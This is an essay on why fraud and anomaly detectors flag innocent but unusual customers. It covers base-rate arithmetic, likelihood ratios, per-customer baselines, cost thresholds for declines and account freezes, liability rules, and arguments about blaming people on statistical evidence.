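# How anomaly detectors should handle customers who are unusual but innocent

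## How anomaly detectors work and why they flag innocent people

An anomaly detector is an automated system that flags cases that look unusual or risky. Banks run them on card payments, pharmacies on prescriptions, benefit offices on claims, and online services, including AI services, on user behaviour. There are too many cases for people to review. One British card company, for example, handled about 350 million transactions a year, according to *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002). Some flagged cases are fraud or abuse, but others belong to customers who are only unusual, such as a patient on a high dose, a traveller with an odd itinerary or a night-shift worker who pays the bills at 4 a.m. Even a detector that works exactly as designed will flag innocent people, often many more of them than fraudsters, mainly for arithmetical reasons.

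### From data to action

When a customer pays by card, the anomaly detector uses the merchant, amount and time of the payment, together with figures computed from the card's history, such as average weekly spending or the location of the last purchase. From these data it computes a score, which is higher the riskier the payment looks. If the score is above a set threshold, the system flags the payment. The flag only signals that the case needs attention. The action that follows may be a text message, a phone call, a refused payment or a frozen account.

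*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on one that their industrial partner uses every day. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, then refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent. The system authorises the payments that pass, and hand-written scoring rules and a statistical model each give them a score. The riskiest few go to investigators, who phone the cardholder and record the payment as genuine or fraudulent. These records become training data for the model. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and they may start ignoring alerts when too many prove false.

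A score in such a system need not be a probability. Investigators choose the scores for their own rules, so a score of 0.95 from a rule does not mean that 95 in 100 such payments are fraud. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual fraud rate.

Three kinds of detector are common, and working systems mix them. Fixed limits flag activity that crosses a threshold set in advance, such as a maximum number of withdrawals a day or, in an illustrative rule from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a purchase on a different continent within an hour of the last one. Limits are easy to program and understand. But Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, who worked on telephone fraud, point out in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* that accounts with heavy or unusual but legitimate calling repeatedly cross the limit, and that raising it lets more fraud through.

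Data matching compares one set of records with another. In the 1990s criminals copied the identity codes of mobile phones and made calls on the owners' accounts, a fraud called cloning. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes one defence, which was to collect the numbers the criminals dialled and raise an alarm on any customer whose calls included enough of those numbers. A customer who rings the same taxi firms and takeaways as a criminal could become a false positive, meaning an innocent customer or legitimate transaction that the detector flags.

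Learned models take their rules from data. A supervised model learns from past cases labelled as fraud or not fraud, so it can find only the types of fraud in the labels, and it also learns the labels' mistakes. In the phone data, when a customer disputed a bill, the company usually credited a whole range of dates, which labelled some of the customer's own calls as fraud. Fawcett and Provost had to remove these before training. An unsupervised model has no labels and picks out the cases most unlike the rest, so it can find new kinds of fraud but also flags honest people with unusual habits.

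Bolton and Hand call the output of all these methods a "suspicion score", and say that it rises when a case is more unusual or more like past fraud. These are different properties, and an innocent customer can have either one. Statistical analysis alone can seldom establish guilt.

Some people use one card for petrol and another for groceries. Buying groceries on the petrol card is rare for them and can set off an alarm, but it doesn't suggest theft, because thieves prefer jewellery and small electrical items, which are easy to resell. Innocent behaviour can also look suspicious. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), on a model trained on payment histories, describes a typical pattern of evasion in which the payer is rejected and goes straight back to the same merchant with a different card. In one cluster made up mostly of evasion, the median gap between attempts was 4.8 minutes, compared with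 22.8 hours elsewhere. An honest shopper who tries another card after the first one fails starts the same way, and the study's data include legitimate histories that resemble the risky ones.

Fraud also often looks ordinary. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines the abuse of discounts and sales bonuses on Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform. In one version of the fraud, a dealer recruits friends and strangers to place one or two cheap orders a day, none of them unusual on its own, and collects a bonus on the sales. Of the users involved in the reported cases, 82% had also shopped legitimately in the previous month.

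Rarity can still be a useful clue. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) reports a run of 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 to one small merchant and about three minutes apart. They had passed as honest until investigators reviewed them after an alarm and confirmed fraud.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent payments.

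| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraud (1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%). The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags (9,990 of 999,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud (800 of 10,790, or 7.4%).

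So 93 of every 100 payments that the detector flags are innocent, even though it flags only 1% of innocent payments. Analysts often quote a tiny false positive rate and infer that a flagged person is probably guilty. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) identifies this error as the classical prosecutor's fallacy. Cahill and colleagues describe the same gap from the investigators' perspective. If 20 cases reach an investigator and 8 prove to be fraud, the company feels that its false alarm rate is 60%, even if the detector flagged only 0.01% of legitimate accounts.

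Even if the bank's detector caught all 1,000 frauds, its precision would rise only to 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise precision to 13.8%. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one in 1,250 innocent payments.

The base rate matters at least as much, and published tests tend to change it, so a bank can learn very little about its own customers from a precision figure reported without its base rate. *SR-Fraud* (2026) reports results on 16,140 payments, of which 813, or 5.04%, are fraud. The test set keeps all the confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate traffic, and the paper states that 5.04% is not the rate in production. The bank's detector, unchanged, would have a precision of about 81% on that test set. Fawcett and Provost tested on data in which 20% of the account-days contained fraud.

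The base rate of fraud also falls as transactions pass through successive detectors. Bolton and Hand cite a card database in which 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent before a conventional detector screened them and 0.1% afterwards. A second detector with the bank's error rates would have a precision of 13.8% on the original transactions but 7.4% on those that remained.

Overall accuracy hides how often a detector flags innocent people. The bank's detector classifies 98.98% of payments correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. When Li and colleagues compared their own system with older ones, they found that one older system was 96% accurate, yet only 14% of the users it flagged were fraudsters.

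### What a 4 a.m. payment proves

The likelihood ratio measures how much a single piece of behaviour should count. It is the number of times commoner the behaviour is among fraudsters than among the innocent. Multiplying it by the odds of fraud beforehand gives the odds of fraud afterwards:

odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

Designers have reason to treat a late-night payment as a warning sign. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes the hour of the transaction among its fraud features because fraud rates in its data rose late at night. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of fraudulent payments and 2% of innocent ones happen late at night, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If 0.1% of all payments are fraudulent, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 999, and the late hour raises them to 10 to 999, a probability of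 about 1%.

Counting the payments gives the same answer. Of the bank's 1,000 frauds, 200 happen in the small hours, and so do 19,980 of its 999,000 innocent payments, including the night-shift worker's. Payments in the small hours are ten times as common among frauds as among innocent payments, but about 99 in 100 of these late payments are still innocent. The bank's whole detector flags 80% of frauds and 1% of innocent payments, a likelihood ratio of 80, so 7.4% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. The evidence would need a ratio of 999 to make a payment as likely to be fraudulent as innocent.

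Designers get strong enough evidence by combining signs of fraud. Three signs with a ratio of 10 each multiply to 1,000, which makes fraud slightly more likely than not, but this only works if the signs are independent. The night worker pays at 4 a.m., logs in from a hospital network instead of a home one, and does not answer when the bank rings at noon. All three signs come from working nights, so multiplying their ratios counts the same fact against the customer three times.

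### Coincidences across many attributes

Large detectors may check hundreds of attributes, based on the intuition that an innocent person might match one or two warning signs but is unlikely to match fifteen. The mathematician Pollanen works out when that intuition fails.

One model checks each person against 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone with any 15 matches is far more likely to flag an innocent person, because there are so many ways to pick 15 attributes out of 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average by chance (1,000 × 0.005). The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a 0.0226% chance of 15 or more matches. In a city of one million innocent people, the system would produce about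 226 false alerts. If the city also contained 100 fraudsters and the system caught every one, 69% of its flags would still be false.

Checking more attributes without raising the threshold produces many more false alerts. In the same model, going from 1,000 attributes to 2,000 raises the average number of chance matches from five to ten, and false alerts from 226 per million people to roughly 83,000.

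Pollanen calls a system unreliable if it will probably produce even one false alert. That standard is far stricter than any bank could meet, so his language of inevitable failure is somewhat too strong. He also assumes that matches are independent, but real attributes tend to occur together, as the night worker's do, which usually makes long runs of matches more common than the formula predicts.

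People also differ in how often they match the attributes a system looks for. In one of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, but residents of one are four times as likely to match any given attribute because the system watches their area more closely. If the system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least three, it produces about 1,400 false alerts in the less watched neighbourhood and about 32,300 in the other, which is 23 times as many.

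He then tests the idea on census records of 30,162 people, using 15 indicators such as self-employment, long working hours, capital gains and foreign birth. He treats everyone as innocent, so every flag is false. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 indicators on average and Black women 1.49, a ratio of about 2.5. At a threshold of three matches, the men's flag rate was 4.1 times the women's, and at seven matches it was 107 times. Asian and Pacific Islander men made up 2% of the records but received 5% of the flags at a threshold of five and 17% at a threshold of eight.

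Raising the threshold from three matches to eight cut the share of people flagged from 41.7% to 0.31%. But 0.31% is only about 94 people, and 17% of them is about 16 men, so the 17% figure is based on very few cases. Pollanen also chose the 15 indicators himself and had no data from a working detector. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A stricter threshold flags fewer innocent people, but a larger share of those it flags are the people who were most exposed to begin with. Such exposure is one source of unequal error rates between groups. A bank customer can be more exposed simply by making more payments. Someone who makes forty payments a week gives a detector ten times as many chances of a coincidence as someone who makes four.

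Innocent customers can also be flagged because of other shoppers they are unknowingly linked to. The detector that Li and colleagues built for Meituan is a learned model that links two shoppers when they buy the same product on the same day and also share something else, such as a shop, a promotion or a location. It treats tight clusters of links as a sign of an organised group. Its precision on a large test set was 91%, far better than the bank's in the worked example. The base rate explains part of the difference, since 1.7% of the users were known fraudsters. By a rough count, the detector also flagged only 0.15% of the innocent users.

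That still came to an estimated 8,431 innocent people. Li and colleagues examined the ten shops with the most of these customers. All ten had real fraud going on at the time, and the customers had merely bought from the same place. Of these customers, 92% had bought the popular products that the fraudsters were after (usually goods like cooking oil, milk and beer), and 79% had made fewer than five purchases in the period.

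Most of them were not harmed, because Meituan does not set penalties from the flag alone. It also applies hand-written rules that take into account how often each flagged user bought and how much they spent. When the researchers applied those rules to all the false positives, 479 were rated medium risk, a number they consider acceptable for the platform. In another case from the same study, a medium-risk rating led to a one-month ban.

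### Normal by one's own history

All of these comparisons are between a customer and other people. A per-customer baseline is a record of what is usual for one customer, so that new activity can be compared with that customer's own past. Fawcett and Provost give the example of a rule that treats night calls from the Bronx as a sign of a cloned phone. The rule may work well for a subscriber who lives in Hartford, Connecticut, but it may repeatedly raise false alarms for one who lives in the Bronx.

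Their remedy was to compare each account with its own past behavior. For thirty days, a monitor records the customer's normal level of the activity a rule describes. For example, a customer might average five minutes of calls from the Bronx a night, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of two minutes. After that, a night with three minutes, which is below average, scores zero. A night with fifteen minutes scores five, because it is five standard deviations above the average. An account with the same average but a larger standard deviation would score lower for the same fifteen minutes.

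Cahill and colleagues use a likelihood ratio that divides the probability of a call under the fraudsters' pattern by its probability under the customer's own pattern, which they call the account's signature. If half of the night worker's payments fall in the small hours, against 20% of fraudulent ones, the ratio for the 4 a.m. payment is 0.4, and the payment now counts as mild evidence of innocence. For a customer who makes one payment in a thousand at that time, the ratio is 200, and the probability of fraud rises from 0.1% to about 17%. Recent systems replace the stored averages with a prediction. *PANTHER* (2025) describes a model that predicts a user's next payment from the sequence of earlier ones, and a fraud model that uses the gap between the predicted and real payments as one input.

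Personal baselines remove some false positives but create others. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues value figures from a cardholder's past because they allow alerts on purchases that are unusual for that person but not suspicious in themselves. When a customer has very regular habits, those figures vary little, so a small departure looks large.

New customers have no history to compare against. Fawcett and Provost's monitors need thirty days free of fraud before they can start. Cahill and colleagues instead give each new account a starting signature borrowed from established customers whose first few calls looked similar, so a newcomer with odd habits looks odd at first by other customers' standards. They borrow signatures because some fraudsters open an account only to abuse it, and an account whose every call is fraudulent would look normal against its own past. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* describes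 another method, "account nurturing", in which the fraudster builds up a record of routine-looking activity before misusing the account.

The other weak point is a sudden change in an honest customer's life. Fawcett and Provost's best single monitor watched for evening calls, because new evening calls on an account often coincided with cloning. An account looks much the same when its owner starts an evening job. A baseline can adapt. Cahill and colleagues update theirs after each call, and in one of their settings a call keeps about 60% of its original weight ten calls later. But to keep fraud out of the baseline, they exclude calls with high fraud scores and include mildly suspicious ones only some of the time. This works for gradual change, but a customer who starts night shifts, leaves a marriage or falls ill abroad may produce a run of high-scoring transactions. None of these enters the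 baseline, so the thirtieth looks as strange as the first. The new habits can start to count as normal only after somebody learns from outside the data that they belong to the customer.

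## The cost of a false accusation against the cost of a missed fraud

In the worked example, 7.4% of the payments that the bank's detector flagged were fraudulent. That rate is high enough to justify texting the cardholder but far too low to justify freezing the account. The usual way to choose between such actions is to compare the expected cost of each with the expected cost of doing nothing.

### One threshold for each action

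Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_miss the cost of letting a fraud through, and C_false the cost of blocking an innocent customer. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold above which the bank should block:

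C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This rule is a simple form of one in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which also accounts for the cost of correct decisions. Elkan points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

Each action a bank can take against suspected fraud needs its own threshold, because some actions harm innocent customers more than others. Suppose a declined card payment costs an innocent customer £20 in time and embarrassment, and the fraud would cost £500. Declining is justified when the chance of fraud is above 20 / 520, or 3.8%. If the bank instead freezes the whole account, and this costs an innocent customer £2,000 in late rent, bounced bills and days on the phone, the threshold for the same £500 fraud is 2,000 / 2,500, or 80%. At a 30% chance of fraud, the bank should decline the payment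 but leave the account open.

| Action | Cost to an innocent customer | Loss if fraud goes through | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text message asking about the payment | £0.50 | £500 | 0.1% |
| Declined payment | £20 | £500 | 3.8% |
| Frozen account | £2,000 | £500 | 80% |

American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* describes cardholders whose phone app alerts them to every payment. Their bank could take an even milder action, approving a slightly risky payment and checking with them afterwards.

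If the bank in the worked example declined all 10,790 flagged payments, it would stop £400,000 of fraud and cost innocent customers about £200,000 in total. On these figures the declines are worthwhile, although 93 of every 100 people refused are innocent. Freezing all the accounts would stop the same £400,000 of fraud but cost innocent customers about £20 million. Declining every flagged payment may still be too much, because 7.4% is the average chance of fraud among them. The 3.8% threshold applies to each payment separately, and the least suspicious ones may well fall below it.

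The 80% figure also makes freezing the account look better than it is, because it compares freezing with doing nothing. Declining the payment would have stopped the £500 loss too. A freeze costs an innocent customer £1,980 more than a decline, so however likely fraud is, a freeze is justified only if further losses are at risk. If the thief would go on to take another £3,000, a freeze is better than a decline when the probability of fraud is above 1,980 / 4,980, or about 40%.

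### Costs that differ from case to case

Real costs depend on the size of the payment. In Elkan's illustration, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent more fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 23%, a $500 payment if it is above 5.5%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. In another text from 2001, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on estimating both the costs and the probabilities, since in practice a bank knows neither for a new case.

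*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold for treating a bank transfer as fraud at the fixed cost of investigating it and contacting the customer, divided by the amount transferred. In its example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through has an expected cost of €100 and checking it costs €10, so the bank should treat it as fraud. By the same formula, the bank should act on a €1,000 payment whenever the probability of fraud is above 1%, even though about 99 in 100 customers just above that threshold are innocent.

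The formula gives such a low threshold because it counts only the bank's own €10 as the cost of a false positive. Höppner and colleagues note that a bank could add a cost for the friction the cardholder experiences. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) found that researchers mostly leave this out and weigh the likely fraud loss against the administrative cost of handling a legitimate payment.

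Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that does include friction. They define it as the fall in the customer's lifetime value to the company, or the price of a coupon, after a needless investigation. Their threshold is

(v × m + c + f) / (v × (m + d) + f)

where v is the price of the order, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of friction. Take a $500 order with a 10% margin, a 90% loss and a $5 investigation. With no friction cost, Amazon would investigate above 11%. A friction cost of $20 raises the threshold to 14%, and one of $100 raises it to 26%. These inputs are invented, but they show how much depends on f. Butler and colleagues also reject the obvious shortcut of multiplying the price by the fraud score, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator,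 including those from honest customers.

All these formulas need calibrated probabilities. Because fraud is rare, engineers often train models on data with extra fraud in it, and the resulting scores are then too high for real traffic. Elkan shows how to correct them. If the training data were half fraud, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. In real traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 999, a probability of 0.4%. A bank that acted on the uncorrected 80% would freeze the account of someone with a 1 in 250 chance of being a fraudster.

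### Who bears the cost of a wrong flag

The £20 and £2,000 are illustrations, and the real figure varies widely with the customer's circumstances. A customer with two other cards loses a minute at the till, but one with a single account and no savings may miss the rent, go without a prescription or lose the child benefit that pays for the week's food. The firm learns of only some of these harms.

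| Cost of a wrong flag | Who bears it | Where the firm sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff time to check and release the case | Firm | Wages |
| Lost fee or lost sale | Card issuer, shop | Sales figures |
| A customer who moves to a rival | Firm | Later, if anyone traces it to the flag |
| Late rent, bounced bills, penalty charges | Customer, landlord | Nowhere |
| Missed medicine, food or travel | Customer, family, sometimes a hospital | Nowhere |
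| Hours on the phone or gathering documents | Customer | Partly, as call-centre costs |
| Shame, or a fraud marker that other banks can see | Customer | Nowhere |
| Late wages when an employer's account is frozen | Employees | Nowhere |

Lifetime value brings some of the customer's loss into the firm's calculation, but unevenly. *The Lifetime Impact of Ecommerce False Declines, Generation by Generation*, from ClearSale, a company that sells fraud prevention, estimates that a baby boomer turned away once may take up to $12,000 of future spending elsewhere, and a Gen Z shopper up to $30,000 over five decades. A firm that put those figures into a formula such as FraudFox's would investigate the older shopper on weaker evidence than the younger one. It would do the same to anyone who spends little, even though a wrongly refused payment probably hurts people with the least money most.

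### What researchers have measured

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), from MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA, estimated the monetary cost of false positives using the bank's data. They built a model with more than 200 features, many drawn from each card's history, and tested it on 1.852 million payments from cards on which fraud had occurred. BBVA's existing system had flagged 289,124 legitimate payments. The new model flagged 133,254, or 54% fewer, and missed about the same number of frauds.

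To estimate the cost of each mistake, the team assumed that half of the refused payments would go through on a second try and that BBVA would lose its 1.75% fee on the rest. The refused payments averaged about €126, so under the existing system each false positive cost about €1.10, against €26 for each missed fraud. The estimate did not include the trouble that a refusal caused the customer.

That price decided which version of the model looked best. With its first settings, the new model flagged only 53,592 legitimate payments but missed some large frauds. Its total cost was €678,283, against €444,560 for BBVA's old system. The team retuned it to concentrate on large payments, which raised false positives to two and a half times their earlier number and cut the total cost to €255,066. From the published totals, the first settings would have been cheaper than the retuned ones if each wrong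 refusal had cost more than about €7. Being refused a €126 payment could plausibly cost a person that much. Wedge and colleagues left the effect of false positives on customer retention to future work.

Newer papers also assume the relative cost of the two errors, and their assumptions differ widely. Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, counts a false positive as 13 times as costly as a missed fraud, because a wrongly rejected shopper may never come back. This ratio comes from the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body, and gives a threshold of 92.9%. *SecureBank* (2025) counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false positive, which gives a threshold of 2%, but describes this ratio as an experimental assumption, not an estimate of banks' actual losses.

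The choice of weights for false accusations and missed frauds matters more than the quality of the model. Bourla's model flagged 1,331 of 118,108 online purchases, and 85.7% of those flagged were fraudulent, a high precision by banking standards. Yet by Bourla's own weights, the store would have done better to flag nothing. The model beat that baseline only after Bourla tightened it to 241 flags, which caught 230 of the 4,064 frauds. By SecureBank's weights, the original 1,331 flags would have cut the total cost by 28%.

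*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud in Brazil, assigns a harm to each refused transfer. Under one policy, the simulated bank refused about 404 legitimate transfers in 20 days, with an average harm of roughly 80 reais each. Human analysts made 361 of those refusals, so the automatic rule was responsible for only a small share. The harm figure comes from the simulation, though, and can't replace asking real customers how a refusal affected them.

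The largest and most quoted figures come from industry surveys. The research firm Javelin estimated in 2015 that 15% of US cardholders had had a payment wrongly declined in the past year, and put the declined amount at almost $118 billion. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts the worldwide amount at $213 billion in 2025, while ClearSale puts it at about $443 billion a year. These two worldwide figures should be close, but one is more than double the other. Javelin's $118 billion is the value of the declined payments, which is much larger than the loss because many customers pay with another card. The surveys are good evidence that wrong declines are common, but they don't reliably measure the cost.

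*Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, explains that false positives are hard to count because once a company blocks a user, it can't be sure whether that user was a fraudster. It could let a random group of suspicious payments through to find out, but that would let real fraud through too. Manual review takes staff and gives noisy answers, and chargebacks, which are payments that cardholders dispute, arrive late. Tocker instead estimates the fraud rate among blocked payments statistically, with errors he considers acceptable in several uses. A firm can use such an estimate to work out how many innocent people it blocked, but good measurements of how much a wrongful freeze harms them seem not to exist.

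### The case for caution

A missed fraud also has a victim, though some victims get their money back quickly. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) finds that US identity-theft victims' own losses fell between 2014 and 2016, and gives the switch to chip cards and better detection by banks as likely reasons. It adds that banks often refund online card fraud easily because the customer still has the card.

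Victims of other frauds may get nothing. *Written testimony Fraud in Focus* (2025), by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a US advocacy group, describes the gaps in protection. Banks treat a wire transfer as the customer's own, even if a criminal sent it, as long as the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. State commercial codes offer no remedy to someone tricked into sending the money. People have lost their life savings this way. Thieves also copy the cards that carry food benefits and empty them. Congress funded refunds only for thefts between October 2022 and September 2024. Households on these benefits usually spend the balance down to zero each month, so a missed fraud harms them about as much as a wrongful freeze.

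If a scam is about to take £40,000 of somebody's savings, the probability of fraud needed to justify a freeze that would cost an innocent customer £2,000 falls from 80% to 4.8%. This is the best argument banks have for stopping customers on thin evidence, and it applies to large transfers that nobody can reverse. An article from the Boston Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, argues more broadly for slower payments because "everyone must be willing to sacrifice some convenience for security". That is a fair reason for a short delay or an extra code, but losing access to one's only account for two weeks is much worse than an inconvenience.

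Banks also lose customers after a fraud. Research from Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business found that when a bank fails to identify the fraudster, newer customers and those with little contact with the bank are more likely to leave. When it does identify the fraudster, these differences mostly disappear. Banks therefore have a commercial reason to name a culprit, which carries some risk of accusing the wrong person.

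### How liability moves the threshold

A firm responds to the costs it bears. Suppose that a wrongful freeze costs the customer £2,000 but costs the bank only £10 in staff time. If the bank owes fraud victims nothing, its threshold is 10 / (10 + 0), or 100%, and it has no financial reason to freeze any account. If the law makes it refund the victim's £500, its threshold drops to 10 / 510, or 2%. The threshold is 80% when everybody's costs are counted, so a refund duty alone would make the bank freeze far too many accounts instead of far too few.

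There is evidence that banks take too little care when they bear no loss. NCLC quotes the head of a small US bank, who says some banks that accept stolen cheques check less carefully because they assume their own risk of loss is "zero or minimal". US courts and regulators have pushed for more care. New York's attorney general sued Citibank over weak security on online wire transfers, and in 2025 a federal court accepted her argument that federal consumer protections cover the first stage of such a transfer. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, ordered Block, the owner of Cash App, to pay up to $175 million in customer refunds and penalties, partly over inadequate fraud detection. *Statement for the Record* (Rust, 2026) also describes the CFPB's suit against the payment network Zelle and three large banks over an estimated $870 million in scam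 losses. The bureau dropped that case in March 2025.

Britain has gone furthest on refunds. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending money, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. In the first year, victims got back £173 million, or 88% of the money lost to scams within the policy's scope, according to *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the banks' conduct regulator. The FCA also tells banks to ensure their crime controls do not cause "unnecessary or overlong account freezing". It gives no count of wrongly frozen accounts with that instruction, so banks have far less information about their wrongful freezes than about their refunds.

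The pressure is stronger with money laundering. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion to US authorities for failing to stop it, and US law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it mistakenly reports as suspicious. If a missed case carried an expected penalty of £50,000, the bank's threshold with the £10 freeze would be 0.02%. Pharmacies face similar pressure. CVS and Walgreens each agreed in 2022 to pay about $5 billion or more over opioids they had dispensed, while patients on high doses have sued CVS for refusing to fill prescriptions.

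Regulators could correct this by making banks compensate innocent customers whose accounts they freeze. If a bank had to pay each of them £2,000, its threshold would return to about 80%. A real difficulty is that fraudsters would claim the compensation too, so the bank would need some way to establish innocence before paying. But a bank that has to compensate only fraud victims, or only wrongly frozen customers, will set its threshold in the wrong place.

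### Adding up costs leaves out who pays them

Expected cost is a total, so it doesn't show how losses are spread among customers, which most people would want to know. A hundred customers who each lose £20 count the same as one who loses £2,000 at once, or one who loses £2,000 over a year through repeated £20 refusals.

In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) train a system on simulated card payments to catch fraud and, as a separate goal, to spread the burden of checks fairly among customers. They think it may be inappropriate to check one continent's payments more often just because more fraud comes from there. They report fairer policies with only a small loss of performance. They also found that treating groups equally does not guarantee equal treatment of individuals, or the other way round, so a firm that wants both has to test for both.

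### Probability and blame

A deeper objection is that probability alone never justifies blaming a particular person. L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) gives the standard example, the gatecrasher paradox. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There were no tickets, so nobody can prove that he paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, and there is a 50.1% chance that this man did not pay, so by that standard he should lose. By the same reasoning, so should all the others, including the 499 who paid, yet nearly everyone thinks the man should win.

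Even if 990 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence, the case against him would still consist entirely of facts about other people. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in her 1986 article *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal link to what the defendant did. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, which asks whether we would have believed the accusation even if it were false. At the rodeo we would have, because an honest man would have sat in the same crowd. They add that if courts fine people on crowd statistics, paying for admission does not protect anyone from a fine, so nobody has a reason to pay.

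Fraud detectors produce gatecrasher cases, such as the honest Meituan shoppers who were flagged for buying from the same shops as real fraudsters. Suppose that 85% of the buyers in such a cluster worked for a dealer. A ban with an 80% threshold would then fall on every buyer, including the honest 15%, who could have avoided it only by shopping elsewhere. Enoch and colleagues propose a useful test, which is to ask whether the system would have flagged a customer if she were honest. For a night worker's 4 a.m. payment, it would have. This test is close to asking for the false positive rate among people like her, which may be far higher than the overall rate.

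One reply is that all evidence is statistical in the end, and Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends generalisation along these lines. A court trusts an eyewitness because eyewitnesses are usually right, and it convicts some innocent people as a result. This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but a weaker defence of the rodeo's organisers, who could have issued tickets, or of a bank that could have phoned the customer.

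Another reply is that precaution differs from blame. A bank that declines a payment isn't judging the customer guilty, just as airport staff accuse nobody when they search every bag. This seems right for text messages and declined payments, where the expected-cost rule is a sensible guide. Closing the account, banning the customer or calling the police does amount to blame. Freezes are harder to classify because a bank imposes them as a precaution, but after a week without wages the customer is in effect being punished.

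A defender of expected cost can also include the wrong of a false accusation in the calculation. If that wrong counts as a harm of £50,000, the bank should accuse a customer of a £500 fraud only when the probability of guilt is above 99%. But for a £450,000 fraud the threshold falls to 10%, so the bank may accuse people who are almost 90% likely to be innocent. Anyone who finds that unacceptable thinks some treatment requires strong evidence about the person, however much money is at stake. On this view, a large potential loss can justify a delay on weak evidence, but not an accusation.

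### The right to be an exception

Every rule learned from data is wrong for some people. In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, first released in 2022, Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should apply even an accurate rule to someone only after taking due care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. They say this care should grow with the harm the decision might do. They ask the decision-maker to consider how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is about this person, and how much harm a mistake would cause.

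A bank can't justify freezing a customer's account on the grounds that its fraud detector is 95% accurate overall. It would have to show what it did to find out whether she was one of the 5% of cases the detector gets wrong. A patient on a rare high dose has a strong claim to the same kind of check, because a model trained mostly on ordinary prescriptions has little data on patients like her, and refusing to fill her prescription could do her serious harm.

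The obvious objection is that a bank can't examine every payment by hand. Cen and Raghavan accept this, and would require only a cursory look where the possible harm is slight. Fraudsters will also claim to be exceptions, and taking more account of the individual can mean collecting more data about her, which some customers would like even less than the flag. The hardest objection is that someone about to lose her savings is an individual too, and a bank that waits until it is sure about the sender may be too late to help her. That seems to me a good reason to hold a large transfer for a few hours. It is a much weaker reason to lock the sender out of the rest of the account. Where the law guarantees a refund, the victim can recover her money, but nobody can undo a missed dose for a patient who couldn't buy her medicine.

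The right to be an exception and the expected-cost rule often lead to the same action, provided the firm considers asking a question as one of its options. In the freeze example, at an 80% chance of fraud, freezing the account and leaving it open each have an expected cost of £400. Any inquiry that would settle the matter for less than that is worth making first, and a phone call costs a few pounds.

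## Which innocent customers are flagged most often

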